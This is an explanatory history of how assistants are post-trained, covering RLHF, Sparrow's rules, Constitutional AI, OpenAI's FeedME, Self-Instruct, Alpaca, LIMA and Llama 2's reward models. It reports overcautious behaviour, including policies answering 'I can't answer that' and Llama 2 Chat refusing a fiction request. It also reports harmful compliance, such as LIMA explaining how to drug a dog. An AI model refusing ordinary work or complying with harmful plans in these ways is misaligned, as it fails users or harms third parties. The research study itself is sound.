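In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues went straight from the distilled model to a reward model and PPO. They considered human feedback, a reward model and reinforcement learning the only essential steps. Reinforcement learning still needed a starting model that could hold a conversation, and Askell and colleagues had found that models without any prompt were very unlikely to keep to the conversational format. The 14 conversations therefore partly served the purpose for which OpenAI used nearly 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations.

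Crowdworkers chatted with the models and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the *more* harmful reply, which Anthropic then treated as the worse one in training. The company collected the comparisons in three batches.

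| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The distilled model, with an early reward model choosing the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced roughly every week | 22,000 | 0 |

For the last batch, the researchers trained new reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks, and gave the crowdworkers the latest policies. A reward model that has seen few very good replies is least reliable on them, and a policy produces such replies as it improves. Christiano and colleagues had encountered the same problem with clips of clumsy Atari play.

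To test whether fresh data helped, Anthropic trained two policies with the same settings on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only the first batch of data, and the other used equal parts of all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three. Since the amount of data was the same, this is good evidence for updating the data, although the benefit could have come partly from the second batch, which involved no reinforcement learning.

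#### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at picking the better reply on the other. Reward models trained on a mixture could learn both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions.

Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that replying "I can't answer that" probably gets a good harmlessness score on almost any provocation, and that it is much easier to learn than being helpful.

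Their data collection made this worse because crowdworkers continued each hostile conversation with the more harmful reply, which left hardly any examples of a thoughtful response once a conversation had gone bad. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of a harmful plan. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others ask crowdworkers to choose the better reply instead.

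#### Effects on ability

Anthropic tested its models on seven standard benchmarks before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher on average when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it contained some. Smaller models' scores fell considerably. The reward models were trained almost entirely on comparisons involving replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made them less suitable for training small models.

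The gain for large models is hard to reconcile with the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues had found at 175 billion parameters, especially since Anthropic mixed in no pretraining text and used a KL penalty a twentieth the size of OpenAI's. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's biggest losses were in translation and reading comprehension, which require written answers, while most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which also requires written answers.

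RLHF also modestly improved large models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on Python code, even though the feedback contained almost no programming. Giving these models a good prompt instead of RLHF worked slightly better.

#### The comparison with hired writers

Anthropic hired professional writers to write high-quality conversations between a person and an assistant. For each of the writers' prompts, the assistant produced 17 replies, and the researchers took the one that the reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred this reply to the writer's own about 57 per cent of the time. For a version of the assistant trained only for helpfulness, the figure was 51 per cent. Other tests ranked the two models differently.

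Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. Many of the prompts were easy and not very realistic, and the same assistant wrote that five is greater than seven. Crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with links that did not work. The result shows that people liked the assistant's replies about as much as a hired writer's, but it does not show that the replies were as good.

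### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divides "harmless" and similar goals into 23 rules. One is "Do not make statements which are threatening", and another forbids financial advice. Each rater received a single rule, tried to make the model break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a rule model that estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a rule. The rule model takes both the rule's text and the conversation as input, so one model can cover all 23 rules.

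A separate reward model learned from raters' choices among several replies. Sparrow could search Google and quote a passage next to its answer, which made facts easier for raters to check.

In reinforcement learning, the reward was the preference score plus the average score across the rules, each rescaled to a similar range. DeepMind also added small automatic rewards for valid and concise replies. It used *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), an older and simpler relative of PPO, with a KL penalty.

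Sparrow also ranked candidate replies when it was in use, as LaMDA did. It wrote eight replies, four of them based on search results, and scored each by multiplying a preference term by the geometric mean of the rule scores. A single clear breach lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. If a reply scores 1 on 22 rules and 0.01 on the last, the average is 0.96 but the geometric mean is 0.82. Ranking requires extra computation for every reply, while reinforcement learning requires it only during training. DeepMind got the best results by using both methods.

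People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. When it answered a factual question with evidence, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time. The experiments also confirmed the conflict that Anthropic had found. Training on preferences alone made the replies more popular but led the model to break more rules. Adding the rule model or including hostile conversations among the training prompts reduced the violations, and doing both worked best.

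Sparrow did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the raters, and the model could often find web pages to support a medical answer. They also suspect that the two rewards sometimes worked against each other. Many of the people who chose between replies had never seen the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them.

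DeepMind's supervised stage used replies that raters had preferred and conversations in which they had found no rule violations. Models had written these replies, so this was SFT without human demonstrations. DeepMind's comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning was also fairer than OpenAI's, because both methods drew on the same pool of judgements. The reinforcement-learned model scored better on both preference and rule-following. SFT was still at some disadvantage, because it trained only on replies that raters had judged favourably, and reinforcement learning used additional prompts.

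### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Anthropic tried to make its assistant less evasive by replacing people's harmlessness comparisons with a language model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) guided the model with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. They argued that anyone can read a short list of principles, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of private labels and understand their combined effect.

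The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. The supervised stage started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and that usually complied with harmful requests. When it was asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. A program then prompted the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When prompted to rewrite the reply, it advised the user against the hacking and gave those reasons. The program repeated the critique and rewrite several times, drawing a principle at random for each round. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final replies.

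This added a supervised stage, which Anthropic's April assistant had lacked. The stage was meant to make the model produce acceptable replies often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce them.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model answers a multiple-choice question about which reply better fits one of the principles. Anthropic mixed these choices with people's comparisons for helpfulness, then trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The paper calls this method *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), although people still supplied all the judgements of helpfulness and the process began with an RLHF model.

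In crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both. They also tended to explain their objections instead of avoiding the subject. Part of the advantage probably came from a change of goal. The human harm labels came from the earlier project, where crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. In the new tests, Anthropic instructed crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. To isolate the effect of AI feedback, Anthropic would have had to collect new human labels under the new instructions. Still, an advantage of the method is that it makes the goal easier to change, because rewriting a principle is much cheaper than collecting labels again.

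A separate test supports the idea that models can judge harm. The researchers wrote 438 pairs of replies in which one reply was known to be better, and made about half of the pairs deliberately difficult. A 52-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step before choosing came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

### text-davinci-002 and the name "RLHF"

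In January 2022 OpenAI made "InstructGPT models" the default in its API, the service through which developers use its models. These were not quite the same as the models that Ouyang and colleagues described. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the deployed versions on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe later.

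Many researchers overlooked the footnote and assumed that text-davinci-002, a model in this series, was an RLHF model. The title of an essay on the forum LessWrong attributed the model's *mode collapse*, a large loss of variety in its answers, to RLHF. In November 2022 the writer published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after discussing the model for months with dozens of people, none of whom had pointed out the mistake.

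OpenAI then released an index of its models in which it called the method "FeedME". This was SFT on demonstrations by people and on model-written answers that labellers had scored seven out of seven. It resembles DeepMind's supervised stage for Sparrow and uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The next model, text-davinci-003, came out at the end of November. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes it as a "true" RLHF model, trained with PPO against a reward model.

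RLHF remained a possible cause of mode collapse after the correction, because other models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF also showed it. The correction also left open whether SFT alone was responsible in text-davinci-002. Jan Leike said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the behavior RLHF produced by imitating their answers.

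Comparisons within the series have similar problems. The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 differ in their base model as well as their fine-tuning, since text-davinci-002 belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, a name OpenAI first made public in the index. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME and text-davinci-003 with PPO, but cautioned that its models might also differ in their training data. Experiments on text-davinci-002 from 2022 are therefore only weak evidence about SFT or RLHF in general.

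People were still arguing about the episode in February 2025, when *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* called it a definitive case of lying. A commenter replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, but that its documentation made this easy to believe. The footnote supports the commenter's view. Even so, OpenAI gave the models in the paper and those in the API the same name, and took about ten months to say how their training differed.

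### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The base model was from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early that year.

For the SFT stage, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the assistant, picked one of the assistant's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the assistant with PPO, and repeated the process several times. Unlike the InstructGPT paper, the post gives no figures for the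 number of trainers, conversations or rankings.

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model. The company attributed this to over-optimisation and to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough. It also acknowledged that when a question was ambiguous, the model usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking.

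ChatGPT also sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI listed three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. And supervised training misled the model because demonstrators and models know different things. Five months later, Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT, gave a talk at Berkeley that centred on this last problem.

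## Open models and the case for instruction tuning alone, 2023

Researchers outside the large laboratories could use ChatGPT but not retrain it, because OpenAI kept its weights and training data private. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a set of base models with up to 65 billion parameters, to academic researchers. The software company Databricks (2023) noted that the LLaMA models were of high quality but did not follow instructions. Few academic groups could pay for annotators, so most left out comparisons and reinforcement learning and built assistants with SFT alone. Many also had a language model write the demonstrations.

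### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues had published a way to do this in *Self-Instruct* (2022), two months before LLaMA came out. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. GPT-3, a base model, then generated the rest.

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by people and two by the model, and puts them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
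2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task (one with a small set of possible answers) or something else.
3. GPT-3 writes an example for the instruction. It usually writes the input first and then the answer. For classification tasks it starts from the answer, because otherwise the inputs tend to be all of one kind. For instance, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences.
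4. The program throws out instructions that overlap too much with existing ones, mention images or graphs, or are too long or too short. The rest join the pool, and the process repeats.

Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and found that 92 per cent described a sensible task, but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable.

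Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its ROUGE-L score on unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which was fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The researchers also wrote 252 requests closer to everyday use, such as drafting emails, and judged the answers themselves. The fine-tuned GPT-3 gave acceptable answers about 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001.

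Apart from the 175 seed tasks, GPT-3 was learning from its own output, much of it wrong. It can't have picked up many new facts that way, so most of the gain must have come from learning to apply its existing knowledge when given an instruction. Beyond about 16,000 instructions, more data helped very little, but when text-davinci-003 rewrote all the answers, the resulting model did about 10 points better.

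### Alpaca and Vicuna

In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford combined this procedure with LLaMA. They used text-davinci-003 in place of GPT-3 to generate 52,000 instructions and answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

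Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result and warned that their test was small. Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974. The group allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competitors.

*Vicuna* (2023), from LMSYS, a team of researchers at several universities, used real conversations instead. ChatGPT users had been posting their chats on a website called ShareGPT, and the team collected about 70,000 of them. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on these chats cost about $300.

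The announcement became famous for the claim that Vicuna had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, the team had GPT-4 score out of ten each model's answers to 80 questions, then added up the scores, which came to 638 for Vicuna and 693 for ChatGPT. A ratio of this kind makes models look closer than they are. By the same method, LLaMA with no fine-tuning had 74 per cent of Vicuna's quality (513 against 694). LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The question-by-question results are more informative. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as highly as ChatGPT's on 45 per cent of the questions.

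### Demonstrations written by volunteers and employees

Other groups thought generated data was too limited. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) objected that it lacked complexity and creativity. They recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Several people could reply to the same message, so each opening prompt grew into a tree of conversations. The collection has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. People wrote about 95 per cent of the messages.

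Volunteers earned points and leaderboard places, while a separate "Trollboard" helped moderators find misbehaving users. A few enthusiasts wrote a large share of the messages. Unlike Alpaca's data, the collection includes rankings of alternative replies, so other groups could use it for both SFT and reward model training.

Databricks wanted data that companies could use freely. Its first model, Dolly, showed that even a base model several years old could learn to follow instructions surprisingly well. Willison wrote in *Free Dolly* that for Dolly 2.0 the company recruited 5,000 employees to help write 15,000 requests and responses, and fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI on that data. VentureBeat reported that Databricks called it the first open, human-generated dataset made to give models the interactivity of ChatGPT.

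### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The strongest argument for SFT alone came from a much smaller dataset. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

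Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

LIMA also beat a version of Alpaca that the team fine-tuned from the same 65-billion-parameter base model on 52 times as many examples. This is the best-controlled of the comparisons because only the fine-tuning data differed.

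The researchers explained these results with their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining. On this view, alignment (here, any training that turns a base model into an assistant) mainly teaches the model which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

Further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6, were consistent with this idea. Filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, but training on up to 16 times as many answers made no difference. Adding a few examples of a missing kind did help, however. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and 45 per cent of its replies in test conversations were excellent.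 After the team added 30 such conversations and retrained the model, 76 per cent were excellent.

LIMA was less reliable than commercial assistants. Its training set had only 13 examples of declining a harmful request, and it responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts. When a user proposed secretly drugging a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that writing careful training examples takes a lot of effort and is hard to scale up.

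### Comparing models before and after tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis token by token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

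The base model ranked the token the tuned model picked first 77.7 per cent of the time, and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts of an answer usually ranked first in both models. The models differed most near the start of an answer, and less as it went on.

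This is good evidence that the base model already had the facts, but it makes the effect of tuning look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and a few of those can determine the rest. For instance, once the chat model has written "I cannot", the base model will also continue with a refusal, so the comparison counts nearly all the tokens that follow as unchanged.

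Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. It works much like the long prompt that Anthropic used in 2021. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored them on safety.

| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
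|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

With the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt did better than the official tuning. Tuning had also made some answers worse. Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and the tuned Mistral model denied that Facebook had changed its company name, a question the base model answered correctly with URIAL. But Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning.

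### Copying ChatGPT's style without its ability

Nearly all of these results depended on people or language models judging which answer looked better. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, checked whether such judgements could be trusted. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output, taken from ShareGPT and other public sources.

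The models trained on ChatGPT's conversations looked good at first, and crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the best one's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the models were no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 afterwards, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

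The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also gave a list 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 per cent. Asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

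Imitation worked much better for narrow goals. After training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the same LLaMA model scored 27 on Natural Questions. Larger base models also improved all results, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on those.

The paper is often cited against LIMA, but both attribute ability mainly to pretraining. They differ on how good the resulting assistants were, and later evidence supports Gudibande and colleagues' distrust of the judges. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the other 46.5 per cent. GPT-4o, judging with the instructions from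 the LIMA study, still preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the other's 0.24 per cent. Its preferences matched the accuracy scores on questions that require combining several facts.

People who argue for SFT alone often treat three different claims as one: that SFT needs little data, that tuning adds no knowledge, and that preference training is unnecessary. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

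### How much data SFT needs

A small dataset is enough to teach style. When Raghavendra and colleagues sorted their models' mistakes by type, errors of format had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples. Errors of reasoning kept falling as they added more. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions with several steps, performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

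$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, for example, each doubling of the data would raise the score by about 15 per cent. LIMA's flat curve therefore seems to come from what Zhou and colleagues measured, which was ChatGPT's opinion of answers to general requests.

According to the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, human datasets of about 10,000 examples gave the best results available soon after ChatGPT's release, but large generated datasets now work best on most tasks. Small datasets can still work well for chat that doesn't require harder skills such as mathematics or code. The chapter suggests about a million prompts as a basis for excellent post-training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

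The amount of SFT needed also depends on the training that follows it. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a small amount of SFT that taught only the form of an answer was enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which then improved its reasoning. The experiments used only one model, with 1 billion parameters. The researchers expect larger models to need less SFT but did not test this.

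### Whether tuning adds knowledge or ability

Tuning can add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a harder one that built on it, such as who that artist's father is. A model they had already fine-tuned to reason in steps was better than the base model at learning the new facts and using them to answer the harder questions.

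Whether tuning adds ability is harder to establish. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of tuning that only changes how a model chooses its words, and adds just that part to a 7-billion-parameter base model. This reduced the model's toxicity score to zero and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 4 to 14 per cent, but the fully tuned model still did clearly better on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier studies suggested.

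A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the base model had the ability all along and needed more examples to bring it out. Without a definition of "ability", no experiment can settle this. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore replaced it with something measurable: the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, when the program can use the model for free. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, this is

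$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's weights or a prompt, and its length includes all of them. LIMA's dataset, a few megabytes of text, and URIAL's prompt, a few kilobytes, therefore both count as short programs. In this version, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

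The team tested three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But getting the best results from base models usually took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-trained models reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

These program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist, so the real gap between base and post-trained models could be smaller. Still, they fit the other evidence well. Pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, but post-training makes those abilities much easier to use. The word "superficial" fairly describes learning an assistant's tone, but not learning to solve mathematics problems reliably.

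### Whether SFT can replace preference training

This claim has the weakest support, because none of the 2023 studies tested it directly by comparing an SFT model with the same model after preference training. LIMA beat text-davinci-003, but the two differ in base model as well as training. People also preferred GPT-4 and Claude, which both had preference training, to LIMA more often than the reverse.

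The other models got some of the benefits of preference training indirectly. Alpaca was trained on text from text-davinci-003 and Vicuna on text from ChatGPT, and OpenAI had trained both of those models with RLHF. Gudibande and colleagues found that models imitating ChatGPT also became less toxic, because they learned to decline as it did. URIAL involves no training, but it also draws on tuned models. Lin and colleagues adapted its general instructions from Llama 2 Chat and modelled its examples on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, including the numbered lists, which they suspected came from OpenAI's reward model. These projects show that a developer can cheaply copy much of an assistant's manner once someone else has trained that assistant on preferences.

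Developers who could afford preference training kept using it. Meta's Llama 2 team also found that training on a modest number of excellent demonstrations worked better than training on a much larger number of ordinary ones, but they still followed it with several rounds of RLHF. By the end of 2023, the open models Zephyr and Tülu 2 had been trained with DPO after SFT, and were rated higher for chat than versions trained with SFT alone.

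## GPT-4, Llama 2 and RLHF in repeated rounds, 2023

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of base models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2-Chat, the assistants built from them. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe the assistants' training in far more detail than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gave for their own models that year. Meta's annotators wrote answers at first, but later they mostly judged them.

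### Why Meta stopped collecting demonstrations

Meta's first round of SFT used public instruction-tuning data, but much of it lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. The team got clearly better results after replacing millions of these examples with several thousand from hired annotators, who wrote both the prompts and the answers. One prompt was a request for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each.

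Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its researchers had manually compared annotators' answers with the SFT model's on 180 examples and were surprised to find that the model's were often about as good. Once a model writes as well as its annotators, it learns little from more of their answers, but it can still learn from their judgments of which of its own answers is better. Meta therefore moved its annotation effort to comparisons.

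A check of 180 examples is weak evidence for such a large decision, but Meta saw the same result in its safety work. After training on a few thousand demonstrations of careful responses to dangerous requests, the model often wrote safe responses that were more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta then switched entirely to RLHF for safety as well.

Demonstrations remained useful for narrow purposes. For example, Meta used 1,000 of them to teach Llama 2 about time. They included questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, whose answer depends on when the question is asked.

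### Comparisons in weekly batches

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and had to choose one. OpenAI's annotators had ranked between four and nine answers to each InstructGPT prompt, but Meta used pairs because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. The two answers came from different versions of the model and were generated at different *temperatures*. A higher temperature makes a model pick less probable tokens more often. The annotator also recorded whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better.

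Llama 2's annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, because an answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as a detailed guide to making a bomb. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke a dangerous answer, chose the safer of two answers, and noted whether each was safe. Both answers were safe in 47 per cent of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35 per cent. In the remaining 18 per cent, only the chosen answer was safe.

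Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 50 for every demonstration and more than eight times as many as Anthropic had made public. It collected them in weekly batches, used them to improve its reward model, and used each improved reward model to train a better assistant.

Before each new round of training, Meta had annotators compare answers from the latest version of the model. Like Anthropic, it needed new comparisons because a reward model trained on an early version's answers is less accurate on a later version's better ones. Meta also mixed in answers from the previous version, so the annotators' choices showed whether the new one was an improvement.

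### Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Since helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a reward model for each. Both started from a version of the chat model, so they had learned the same facts as the model they scored. A reward model that had learned less might give high scores to invented facts because it could not identify them as false.

The loss is InstructGPT's with one addition, a *margin* $m$:

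$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin is larger when the annotator's preference was stronger. In the earlier example, the scores of the two answers about the blue sky were 1.8 apart, which gives a loss of 0.15 without a margin. If the annotator had called the first answer significantly better and the margin were 1, the loss would be 0.37, and training would push the scores apart about twice as hard. The margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose two answers differed clearly.

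Meta tested the reward models on comparisons it had kept out of training. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Annotator's judgement of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons | Safety model on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
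| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The low averages come largely from pairs of similar answers, on which annotators also agreed with each other less. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the assistant. GPT-4, asked to choose the better answer, scored about 58 per cent on both sets. The reward models' accuracy was still rising with more comparisons and larger model sizes, which gave Meta a reason to keep paying for annotation.

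The results only partly support using separate models for helpfulness and safety. The safety model scored 56.2 per cent on helpfulness comparisons, so it could not have done both jobs. But the helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, scored 62.8 per cent on safety, less than two points below the safety model. The safety model's lead was larger where one answer was significantly better (94.3 against 89.9 per cent).

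### Combining the two scores

PPO needs a single reward for each answer. Write $r_s$ for the safety score and $r_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta's rule was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } r_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ r_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a user asks for a lasagne recipe, which nobody would tag as risky. An answer that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.7. If the recipe includes a poisonous mushroom and the safety score drops to 0.05, the reward is 0.05, however clear the instructions are.

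For a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score has no effect. Training then rewards the policy for explaining its objection or offering an alternative, rather than simply refusing, only if the safety model scores such answers higher. In its guidelines for good responses, Meta did ask for an explanation of the risks and for further information where possible.

On the safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe. But only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers scored that low, so for untagged prompts the rule missed nearly half of them. Before using the combined score in PPO, the program converted it to an unbounded scale and standardised it, which made training more stable and helped balance the reward against the KL penalty.

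### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. Up to version 4, it used only rejection sampling, in which the latest 70-billion-parameter model generated answers and the best reward model available at the time scored them. Anthropic had also used a reward model to choose among answers, but Meta then trained on the chosen ones.

Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, all from the same fixed model. PPO, as Meta ran it, generates one answer per prompt and updates the model after each batch, so later answers come from the updated model. Repeating rejection sampling with each new version of the model makes this difference smaller.

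Sampling more answers raises the score of the best one, while the median stays the same. The gap between the two indicates how much a round of rejection sampling could gain. A higher temperature can widen the gap by making the answers more varied, but the best temperature changed during training, so Meta had to readjust it between rounds. With 10 to 100 samples from an RLHF version, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3.

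Meta used rejection sampling only on the largest model. Meta fine-tuned the smaller ones on the largest model's answers, so the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat learned part of its behaviour by imitating a model ten times its size.

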